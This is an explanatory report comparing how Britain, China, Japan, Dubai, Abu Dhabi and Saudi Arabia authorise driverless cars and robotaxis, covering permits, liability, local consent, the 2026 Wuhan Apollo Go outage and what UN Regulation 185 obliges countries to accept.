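The Automated Vehicles Act, which applies to England, Scotland and Wales, received royal assent on 20 May 2024. It centres on authorisation, the transport secretary's decision that a vehicle may count as self-driving. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) summarises section 1 as saying that a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a watchful human doesn't qualify.

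The act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average human driver, because average figures include drunk, tired and reckless drivers.

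It is also harder to measure. British roads had about five deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, according to official statistics, roughly half the American rate. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below even that average, and nobody publishes a death rate for careful drivers alone.

The British government therefore proposes to judge vehicles by how they drive. *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation paper of 17 June, set out draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. There are ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS. The government's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups them under five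 themes: vehicle control, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. An examiner can observe these behaviours in a test, but can't measure a death rate that way. However, a vehicle may do well on a list drawn from human behaviour and still fail in ways no human would, for instance by stopping suddenly because it misreads a picture on a van.

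Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how it drives. This will usually be the system's developer or the vehicle's manufacturer, according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). The company must make sure that the vehicle meets the standard and continues to meet it. Regulators will be able to fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, will be a crime, and senior managers can be liable too. British law thus comes close to Bryant Walker Smith's observation that in a sense the company drives the car, although the act does not call the company a driver.

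### The person in the driving seat

The act distinguishes two kinds of journey. In one, a person called the user-in-charge sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself, and must be able to take over if the car signals them to. While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, for example, the regulator takes it up with the company.

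If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and gives them enough time, the immunity ends when that time runs out. A user-in-charge who sleeps through the warning is responsible for what follows. The immunity also doesn't cover duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car and having children wear seat belts.

On other journeys, such as robotaxi rides, nobody needs to be in charge, and the passengers have no responsibility for the driving. The act instead requires a licensed "no user-in-charge operator" to detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator is a company, whereas Germany requires a named person with technical qualifications. The authorised entity and the operator may be the same company or different ones. If a Leeds taxi firm maintained and monitored cars that used Waymo's technology, Waymo would be responsible for the software and the taxi firm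 for problems such as a flat tyre.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so victims don't have to work out who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### The pilots of 2026

The British government intends to have the whole Automated Vehicles Act in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it decided to allow small commercial services before then, and the permit scheme for passenger services opened on 15 May 2026.

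Until full implementation, a pilot has to combine the new permits with older law. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the steps. The vehicle needs approval and registration. If it can't meet an existing rule, such as one that assumes a driver, it also needs a Vehicle Special Order. The order exempts the vehicle only from the rules it names, according to the official guidance for emergency services, *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*. The government must then list the vehicle, under the 2018 act, as able to drive itself safely in at least some circumstances.

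A special order looks much like the American exemption that Zoox obtained, but the test is broader. The US federal regulator could compare only the safety of the vehicle itself. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency also assesses how well the system drives, its cyber security and software updates, and how the company manages the operation, according to the agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). To assess the driving, it has used the latest draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*. Britain therefore didn't have to write its own technical rules before starting.

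A company that wants to carry passengers in Britain applies for a permit to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). The agency asks for plans on safety, incidents, safeguarding and accessibility, and for evidence of the company's finances, according to its *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*. It reads the documents, visits the operation and inspects the vehicles. It can do this while the certification agency is still examining the car, which could save months compared with California, where a company needs its deployment permit before it can charge for driverless rides. Permits may last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*.

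During the pilots, police and councils deal with traffic offences as usual, which may mean sending a penalty notice to the registered keeper. Once the act is fully in force, a system of civil penalties for authorised vehicles will replace this.

London's first paid service ran under minicab licensing rather than the new scheme. On 3 September Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, or minicabs, which must have a person in the driving seat who stays legally responsible. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called it the city's first self-driving taxi service, but it does not count as self-driving under the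 2024 act because a person is watching the road and ready to intervene.

As of April, Waymo planned to launch fully driverless rides in London by September, according to *DfT sets out criteria for companies planning fully driverless pilots* (Huseyin, 2026). On 4 September, Popa reported that no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. In October, the Transport Committee still expected launches "later this year".

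### Local consent

Under section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a permit for a service that resembles a taxi or minicab needs the consent of every local licensing authority in whose area it may run. A service running between Leeds and Bradford, for example, would need both councils to agree. Bus-like services need consent in places where a public body franchises the buses. The government must also consult road authorities likely to be substantially affected, but it can overrule them.

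A licensing authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. It can't attach conditions at that stage, so bargaining over the number of cars or the pick-up points has to happen before the formal request. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. If it refuses with reasons, the application ends, and the act provides no specific right of appeal. The company needs consent again to change its permit, for example to add vehicles, but the government can restrict or withdraw a permit without the authority's agreement.

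British councils can veto a driverless service, a power that San Diego's transit agency wanted and California denied it. The guidance suggests that councils consider matters such as local transport policy, operating hours, parking and empty cruising. Under the guidance, they do not need to assess whether the vehicle can drive itself safely, because national agencies do that.

Separating safety certification from local consent is sensible on paper, but in London the Transport Committee already wants Transport for London to weigh road danger when it decides on consent. Its members were unconvinced that safety studies from American cities would hold on London's complicated streets, and they heard Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the robotaxis arrived there, question the companies' claims. Their doubt is reasonable, since none of those cities has London's road layout.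 But a second safety assessment by a body without access to the company's data would probably add delay and little knowledge. The certification agency is better placed to demand evidence from London streets, and Transport for London could reasonably make its consent depend on seeing the result.

The committee's other objections concern matters that local authorities handle. The vehicles on trial can't take wheelchairs, and without a driver nobody would help an older passenger to the door. The committee heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or taken ill. Private hire drivers told it that they feared for their livelihoods. It concluded that the government should give Transport for London full power to license these services. Until then, Transport for London's only real chance to influence a service is the consent decision. By October it had not published guidance on how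 it would decide, so a company applying in London couldn't know the criteria.

### One company's list of consents

Our company would now need the following. The last column assumes that the government keeps to its timetable.

| Question | Munich | Leeds, as a pilot | Leeds, after full implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the car acceptable? | EU type approval of the vehicle and its driving system, or a German operating permit | Vehicle approval, plus a special order for any rule the car can't meet | Vehicle approval |
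| Can it drive itself? | Part of the same approval | Listing under the 2018 act | Authorisation, with a company that answers for the driving |
| Who handles problems on the road? | A technical supervisor; no separate licence | The permit holder and its partners | A licensed operator |
| Where may it drive? | Operating area approval from the Bavarian authority | Limits in the listing and the permit | Limits in the authorisation and the permit |
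| May it have number plates? | Registration | Registration | Registration |
| May it carry paying passengers? | Licence under the Passenger Transport Act | National permit, with Leeds council's consent | National permit, with Leeds council's consent |

The hardest part for a newcomer is likely to be the vehicle approval in Munich and perhaps the council's consent in Leeds, where the council can end the application with one letter giving its reasons. If the company expanded from Munich to Vienna, its EU certificate would remain valid, but Austria would apply its own law on streets, supervision and passengers. If it expanded from Leeds to Bristol, it would keep the same national regulators and rules, but it would need a change to its permit, the consent of another council and, if its first listing covered only Leeds, a wider listing. British approvals would be valid in Vienna, and the EU certificate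 in Bristol, only if the authorities there chose to accept them or a treaty obliged them to.

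## How do China, Japan and the Gulf states authorise driverless cars?

China let its cities issue permits under provisional national rules, and people in several cities could pay for a ride in a car with nobody at the wheel while the national traffic law still assumed a human driver. The government did not submit a chapter on automated driving to the legislature until August 2026. Germany and Britain, by contrast, passed statutes before the cars arrived. Japan has a national statute and a small number of slow shuttles and buses. In the Gulf, the transport authorities that decide who may run robotaxis also want them for their own plans.

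### China: ministries make the rules, cities issue the permits

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle models manufacturers may sell, the Ministry of Public Security runs the traffic police and vehicle registration, and the Ministry of Transport regulates passenger and freight services. In 2021 the three ministries issued joint rules for trials on public roads. City governments choose the test roads, examine applicants and grant permits.

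In China, a company usually starts with road testing and then moves to "demonstration application", in which the cars carry people or goods on trial. Before this second stage, the 2021 rules require at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of automated driving in the area concerned, with no traffic offence and no crash for which the company was responsible. California requires 50,000 miles for each testing stage. Meeting the Chinese requirement therefore shows little more than that the car can follow the route.

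The next stage is demonstration operation, when the company may start charging fares. The electric-car maker Xpeng received a demonstration licence for its robotaxis in Guangzhou in October 2026. The licence covers the entire city, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the last major test before approval for commercial operation.

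Other permissions are much narrower. In July the ride-hailing company CaoCao began testing cars without a safety operator on board in one district of Hangzhou, where they take ride requests only from designated stations (Monika 2026, *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads in Hangzhou*). Each city grants its own permissions, although some accept one another's test results.

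Passenger services also come under guidance that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023. A fully automated taxi may run with only a remote safety officer if the city government agrees, and one officer may supervise no more than three cars. Germany sets no such ratio. The Chinese limit makes a robotaxi more expensive to run, but it should help when many cars break down at once.

### Shenzhen and Beijing

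Two cities have gone beyond issuing permits and written their own regulations. Shenzhen is a special economic zone, and its legislature may depart from national law on some matters. Its regulation took effect on 1 August 2022 and allows fully automated cars to run without a driver in areas that the traffic police designate. It also lets the city keep a catalogue of approved models, which manufacturers may sell inside the zone even if the national ministry has not listed them.

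Shenzhen also set rules on liability. If somebody is in the driver's seat, that person is liable for traffic offences and for damage when the car is at fault. If nobody is, the car's owner or manager compensates the victim and may then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. A private owner therefore bears the risk of a system they did not design and cannot inspect, at least until a court finds a defect.

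Beijing's regulation has applied since 1 April 2025 and covers cars from Level 3 upwards. It sets out stages from road testing through demonstration to a pilot of ordinary road use. It supports automated driving in buses, taxis and, for the first time, private cars, whose owners don't have the control room and mechanics that a robotaxi company has.

Shenzhen has since revised its testing rules. According to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026), the city now sorts its roads into tiers and supports tests with nobody in the car.

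### Two Level 3 models

Neither city could open the national market to a car model, and the industry ministry moved cautiously in doing so. It announced a pilot scheme with three other ministries in November 2023, chose nine groups of companies in June 2024, and conditionally admitted two Level 3 models in December 2025. The last column gives the number of cars that received plates that month, according to Chinese media.

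| Model | City | When the system may drive | Roads | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changan Deepal SL03 | Chongqing | In traffic jams, up to 50 km/h, in one lane | Inner Ring and New Inner Ring expressways, Yudu Avenue | 46 |
| Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing | Up to 80 km/h, in one lane | Beijing–Taipei, Daxing Airport and Daxing Airport North Line expressways, in part | 3 |

Members of the public could not buy one of these cars and switch the system on themselves. Companies linked to the manufacturers ran the fleets, so the ministry knew who was responsible for every vehicle. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) paraphrases experts who called this first step a controlled experiment for gathering data, which is a fair description because it involved only a few dozen cars on half a dozen roads.

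Cities have given many more manufacturers Level 3 test permits, which do not allow sales. Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province received one from Hefei in October 2026. Headlines about a company "winning Level 3 approval" in China often refer to one of these test permits.

### The Wuhan outage and the freeze on permits

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in live traffic across Wuhan. The AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* puts the number at 100 or more and notes that police reported no injuries. The fullest account is a column on the news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which is a weaker source than an official investigation. It puts the number at 80 to 100 and attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The software then stopped each car where it was, including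 on the city's ring roads, and other drivers hit some of them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours until traffic police arrived, because neither the emergency button nor the telephone in the car brought help.

Baidu's Wuhan service shut down the next day. Most of the cars were still in car parks under covers a hundred days later.

National regulators responded to the Baidu outage by restricting the whole industry. In April the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilots and told local governments to carry out a full self-inspection, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China also stopped issuing new Level 4 licences, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting pilots or entering new cities, according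 to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Reuters could not verify the freeze at the time, and the three agencies did not answer its questions.

By July some cities were issuing permits again, according to a Straits Times report that AutoTechInsight summarises in *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. Momenta, which develops driving software, got one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. The halt had lasted about three months, and CaoCao and Xpeng got their permits within the next three months.

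China stopped every company because of Baidu's failure, whereas California's freeway ban in November applied only to Waymo, the company whose cars had failed. China's approach was hard on Baidu's rivals but had some logic, since any fleet that relies on a remote link might fail in the same way. Its weakness was secrecy, because a company planning to enter a new city in April had no published order, criteria or end date to work from.

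### The mandatory standard

China approved its first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721—2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver, as China's industry ministry explains in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). This is close to Britain's "careful and competent" driver, and equally hard to express as a crash rate. The ministry therefore prescribes a three-part examination. Inspectors check whether the manufacturer can manage safety, from design through to cars already on the road. They also check that the product's safety file is complete and robust. An independent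 testing organisation then tests the system on a track, on public roads and in simulation, following a separate published method for each.

Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the person in the driving seat can take over. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users, for example on their websites or the car's display as well as in the manual.

According to the ifeng column, the version of the standard completed in June requires the system to fall back on its own equipment and handle the situation reasonably if the connection is unstable or remote help fails. In the Wuhan outage, the cars acted on their own when they lost the connection, by stopping in the lane. The rule will prevent a repeat only if examiners reject that response on a ring road and require cars to move out of traffic before stopping.

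The ministry describes the standard as the baseline for admitting products to the market. Robotaxis have mostly run on temporary test plates without going through product admission, so how soon the standard affects existing fleets will depend on whether cities require it in their permits. The ministry also says the standard is more detailed than the United Nations regulation of June 2026. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China led the drafting of that regulation's core content.

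### The traffic law

China's Road Traffic Safety Law has been in force since 2004 and has never covered self-driving cars. A revision of 170 articles had its first reading in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, on 25 August 2026. The committee published the text three days later for 30 days of comment, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). Bills normally go through three readings before a vote, and cities continue to rely on the provisional rules until the revision takes effect.

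Under China's draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, a driverless car may use the road once it has passed a test of its compliance with traffic rules and its keeper has registered it. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) lists this condition along with compulsory insurance and a ban on exaggerated advertising. The draft treats a car with only driver assistance, or one whose automated system is switched off, as an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

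The largest change concerns traffic offences. If a car runs a red light while its system is driving, the police would deal with the manufacturer, or with the importer if the car came from abroad. A manufacturer that believes its system had nothing to do with the offence would have to prove it, according to Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026). This is sensible because the manufacturer, not the passenger, has the software records. After a crash, the police could also demand the car's data.

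In *道路交通安全法首次大修 为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (Liu, 2026), Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, says the existing rules cannot apply directly to automated cars because the system, not the user, is driving. Zheng expects the change to reassure buyers. It would improve on Shenzhen's rule for someone in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car.

The draft leaves two matters to later measures. The police ministry will lead the drafting of the procedure for handling offences, including any rule on how many a manufacturer may accumulate before it faces a penalty heavier than a fine. The State Council, China's cabinet, will write the insurance rules. The draft provisions on offences hold the manufacturer responsible for violations such as running a red light, but they do not by themselves move civil liability for injuries from the car's owner to its manufacturer.

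### Japan: one permission for the vehicle, one for the operation

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022, and since 1 April 2023 a company may run a Level 4 service without a driver if it holds two permissions.

Japan's transport ministry first approves the car's automated system, under vehicle legislation in force since 2020, and sets the conditions in which the system may operate, such as a named route, a top speed and dry weather. In November 2020 the ministry used the same legislation to approve the Honda Legend, which became the first Level 3 car on sale anywhere.

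The second permission comes from the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the local police. The operator submits a plan describing the route, hours, vehicles and staff. Before agreeing, the commission must consult the transport ministry and the mayor of each municipality on the route. It must also find that the service will not seriously obstruct other traffic and that it carries people or goods in a way that benefits local residents. A private owner commuting in a driverless car can't meet the last condition, so in practice Japan's Level 4 law is for public transport.

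The operator must appoint a supervisor, in the vehicle or at a remote screen, who responds to breakdowns and crashes. The commission can give the operator instructions and can suspend or cancel the permission. A service that carries paying passengers needs a transport business licence or registration in addition to the two permissions.

Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture, opened the first service in May 2023. Its seven-seat carts travel at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway line. That October a cart touched a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the operator stopped the service until March 2024. Public bodies involved in the project said the camera system had not been trained enough to recognise a bicycle from that angle.

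Larger vehicles followed. A bus in Matsuyama, on the island of Shikoku, began running at Level 4 in December 2024, and another in Hitachi, north of Tokyo, began in early 2025 on a road built for buses. Shuttles have also received permission at a business complex beside Tokyo's Haneda airport and in Kamishihoro, a town in Hokkaido. The government wanted services in about 50 places by fiscal year 2025 and more than 100 by 2027, but only around ten places had Level 4 permission by spring 2025.

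Slow approval was part of the problem. The government found in 2024 that the procedures could take about 11 months and set out to cut them to two. The other cause was that Japan aimed the services at towns that are losing both bus drivers and passengers, where routes bring in too little money to attract the companies with the best technology. Waymo chose Tokyo when it came to Japan in April 2025, and it began with people driving its cars to map the streets.

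### The Gulf: the sponsor is also the regulator

In April 2023, Dubai's ruler issued Law No. 9 of 2023 on the operation of autonomous vehicles. It leaves nearly every decision to the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), which sets the technical requirements, tests and licenses the vehicles, licenses the operators, and chooses the roads. The operator compensates anyone the vehicle injures and may then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. Fines run from 500 to 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400) and can rise to 50,000 for repeated offences.

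No American or European company can get so much from a single office. The RTA also has to meet Dubai's 2030 target for autonomous transport, runs the metro and buses, and negotiates with robotaxi companies over how many cars they will bring. Its officials would therefore delay their own programme whenever they held back a permit on safety grounds.

Dubai's experience with its first partner shows the risk of committing early. In 2021 its Roads and Transport Authority agreed that Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, would supply up to 4,000 robotaxis by 2030. Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in 2024. Dubai then turned to several companies at the same time. WeRide began carrying passengers through the Uber app in December 2025, with a specialist in the car. Baidu agreed in 2025 to bring 100 cars at first and at least 1,000 later,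 and in January 2026 it received the emirate's first permit to test with nobody inside.

Abu Dhabi moved faster than neighbouring Dubai. Federal authorities licensed WeRide for road trials in 2023, and in late 2025 the company received permission to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. The service opened that November on Yas Island, a leisure district with wide roads. A new federal traffic law covering self-driving vehicles took effect in March 2025, but Dubai and Abu Dhabi each kept their own transport regulator.

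Saudi Arabia relied on permits rather than a dedicated statute. Its Transport General Authority launched a pilot in Riyadh in July 2025 with WeRide, Uber and a local partner, with safety operators on board and routes that included the airport. The authority both promoted and licensed the pilot, much as Dubai's RTA does. Such permits are quick to issue, but they give companies less protection if the authority changes its mind, because no statute sets out when it may do so.

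### Responsibility, speed and openness

Japan and Dubai put the duty of care on the operator, which works as long as operators are bus companies or robotaxi firms with staff and insurance. China's draft would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic offences, which suits privately owned cars better. The difference matters when several companies share a service. If a WeRide car on the Uber app hits a cyclist in Dubai, the cyclist claims from the licensed operator and does not have to work out whose software braked late. Under the Chinese draft, the police would pursue the manufacturer even if another company wrote the software, and the two would have to divide the cost by contract.

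A Gulf authority can widen a permit fastest because it needs nobody else's consent. A Chinese city can be nearly as quick, as Xpeng's city-wide licence suggests, but national ministries can stop every city at once. Japan is the slowest because an operator must return to the commission to change its approved route, though this procedure gives a mayor a say on each new street.

The public sees little of the safety evidence in any of these countries. Japan discloses the most, partly because its services are few and public bodies pay for many of them. Even a cart touching an empty bicycle there led to a public explanation. Chinese regulators will examine a safety file for each model, and under the draft law police could demand data after a crash, but neither measure would make the material public. People learned of the April freeze from anonymous officials. Gulf authorities announce launches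 and fleet sizes, but by early 2026 none of them published crash reports as American regulators do. A foreign regulator who wanted to rely on a million driverless kilometres in Wuhan or Abu Dhabi would mostly have to trust the company's figures.

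## What does the UN regulation of 2026 oblige countries to accept?

Officials can usually disregard a foreign company's safety figures if they doubt them, but a foreign authority's certificate is harder to disregard because a United Nations treaty obliges many countries to accept one another's vehicle approvals. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation under that treaty for cars that drive themselves. Once it is in force, countries that apply it will have to accept each other's approvals of driving systems, but each will still decide whether cars with those systems may drive themselves on its roads.

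### Two treaties

Governments negotiate vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) in Geneva. The *Blue Book* (2019), UNECE's official guide to WP.29, describes it as the only global forum for this purpose. WP.29 works under two treaties, and a country's obligations depend on which of them it has joined.

The 1958 Agreement is based on type approval. If the German authority tests a headlamp against the UN regulation on headlamps and approves it, the manufacturer can sell it in Japan without a Japanese test, provided Japan applies the same regulation. The United Nations lists 60 parties, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Australia issues no type approvals of its own, as its delegate pointed out in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), but it can accept those of other parties. The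 treaty also mentions self-certification, but parties must recognise only type approvals.

The United States, Canada and China never joined the 1958 Agreement. They belong to the 1998 Agreement, under which countries agree a common technical text and then decide separately whether and how to adopt it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, calls these texts non-binding templates. A government that votes for one must start its own procedure for considering it, but can still reject it. Even if China and Canada both copied a text word for word, neither would have to accept a car that the other had tested.

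| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text on automated driving | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Main parties | EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia | United States, China, Canada, and also the EU, Britain and Japan |
| Duty of a country that takes part | Accept other countries' approvals, if it applies the regulation | Consider putting the text into its own law |
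| Who reviews the manufacturer's safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |

The two texts share a technical core that a group of regulators and industry experts had been drafting since 2019. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) estimates that the whole effort took roughly ten years.

China has already used the 1998 text. Its industry ministry approved the mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems five weeks after the Geneva vote. According to Xinhua, Chinese officials had contributed test data and dozens of technical proposals to the global text, and the ministry planned to base its own standard on it. A manufacturer can reuse much of its evidence in Europe and China, but it must still go through both examinations.

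The UN regulation fits American law less well. In January 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future domestic rules, to help settle the US position, and the United States supported the final text. But the Safety Act requires federal standards to be stated in objective terms, so that a laboratory can test a car and get a clear result, whereas a safety case depends on an assessor's judgement. NHTSA can more easily use the text in its voluntary guidance, whose possible chapters, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include safety management and the reporting of data from cars in service.

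### From the vote to the obligation

The forum adopted both texts on 24 June 2026. It also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles without driver controls, according to UN News. NHTSA is changing its own standards in the same way, but a few at a time, which is why Zoox needed a waiver.

After the vote on Regulation 185, the United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027. UN News reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

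Thirteen of the 60 parties would have to object to stop the regulation. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 members, so it could block the text alone, but its delegates praised the drafts throughout the spring. A collective rejection is therefore very unlikely.

A country can stay out of the regulation by telling the UN that it disagrees, or that it agrees but won't apply the regulation yet. The UN will name these countries when it announces the adoption, so the final list of participants won't be available before the end of January. A country that stays out can join later on 60 days' notice, and one that has joined can leave on a year's notice.

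### What a manufacturer must show

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers with automated driving systems at Level 3 or above. Driver assistance falls under other regulations, mainly No. 171.

The drafters relied more on the manufacturer's own procedures and evidence than on fixed tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March. This was probably unavoidable. One test can cover every headlamp, but a robotaxi in Munich and a driverless lorry on a Japanese motorway face different hazards, and a manufacturer that knew the exact test could tune its system to pass it.

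The authority first audits the company's safety management system, which must cover the driving system from design to retirement. The company then submits its safety case. For example, it might claim that the car gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings, argue that its sensors detect them early enough to stop, and support this with results from night tests.

The evidence has to come from simulation, track driving and real roads. A simulation counts only if the company can show that its results are credible. In May 2026 the drafting group was working on guidance for assessors, and GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals that give some idea of the detail. If a test car is involved in a crash, the company has to find the root cause and, where the system played a part, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The people who try the system should include a range of likely users, not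 only engineers. The authority may also run its own tests at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) or outside it, for example to see how the car responds when it starts to snow.

The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is worded nearly the same as the one in the British act and is just as hard to measure. The guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply it and allow for national differences, so a company could use one model of a careful driver in Sweden and another in Italy.

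The rules also deal with behaviour that has caused trouble in American and Chinese cities. A car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, though it may make others slow down in ordinary situations such as joining a motorway. It must also be able to respond to police instructions. Under a British proposal for the guidance, the manufacturer could do this by having remote staff step in or by letting the officer drive the car away.

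Weeks before the vote, experts were still discussing how to define other road users. One from Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and some others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts postponed the question until July. The draft already lists animal behaviour among the things a system must handle, in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists.

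After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report serious events to the authorities, and fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data. The European Commission has been looking for warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. Research it presented in October tested two simple measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Such measures could help a regulator judge a fleet of 50 cars, because a fleet that small will almost never have a fatal crash. However, they were tested on crashes involving human drivers, and an automated system's failures may begin differently.

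### What a country has to accept

Article 3 of the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016) requires countries applying a regulation to accept approvals "for the placement in their markets" without requiring "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". If Britain applies Regulation 185 and the company planning robotaxis in Munich and Leeds gets its approval in Germany, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency cannot make the company repeat the track tests or write a new safety case for the same approval.

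A country may keep its own stricter rules, but it must accept the UN approval as an alternative to them. If Japan wrote a tougher rule on detecting cyclists, that rule would bind manufacturers that applied for approval under Japanese rules, but not those with a UN approval issued by Germany.

Manufacturers can also choose where to apply, which gives them a reason to look for the most lenient authority. This hardly matters for headlamps, because any competent laboratory will measure the same brightness, but two authorities may well disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Britain also found in September, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that some requirements in the regulation have no provision on how to assess them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. On those points each authority has to work out its own approach, and every other country has to accept the result.

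The treaty offers some protection against approvals from a weak authority. A country may grant approvals only if it has the technical competence, and it must share the information behind a decision if another country asks. But the country receiving an approval may have nobody able to assess that information. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether the draft's clause on the competence of authorities would also apply to countries receiving approvals. The British delegate answered that it applied only to countries granting them.

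If cars with a valid approval don't meet the regulation, the receiving country must first tell the authority that approved them, which must get the fault corrected. If the fault is technical, other countries may ban the sale and use of the cars in the meantime, after considering the effect on safety. If the cars still don't conform after three months, the authority must withdraw the approval unless it obtains an extension of up to three more months.

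This power could be broader for driving systems than for parts. A country can't ban a headlamp on the grounds that the UN brightness limit is too low. But Regulation 185 requires a system to be free of unreasonable risk, so a country whose cyclists were being hit could argue that the cars broke the regulation. The authority that granted the approval might disagree, and the two would have to negotiate.

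An approval under Regulation 185 also covers only the driving system, so the car needs separate approvals for its brakes, lights, crash protection and much else. The EU's limit of 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year applies to the whole vehicle, so a UN approval of the driving system probably wouldn't lift it. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the regulation into its own type approval rules soon after adoption, and the Commission could decide then whether the limit still applies.

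### What acceptance leaves open

The right to place a car on the market is a right to sell it. The treaty does not guarantee that the buyer may turn on the driving system on any particular road or carry paying passengers.

Our company would therefore still need most of the consents on its list after winning German approval. In Leeds it would need a passenger permit and the council's agreement, and in Japan it would need permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. Within the EU's own market, too, member states keep control of traffic and local transport services.

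Traffic law is the hardest part to separate from the vehicle itself. Regulation 185 requires the system to obey traffic rules, which differ from country to country. A brake works the same way in Germany and Spain, but a system that follows German priority rules may drive illegally in Spain, so somebody has to check it against Spanish law. If the German authority does this, its officials in Flensburg must judge compliance with a foreign traffic code. If the Spanish authority does it, the company faces something close to a second approval.

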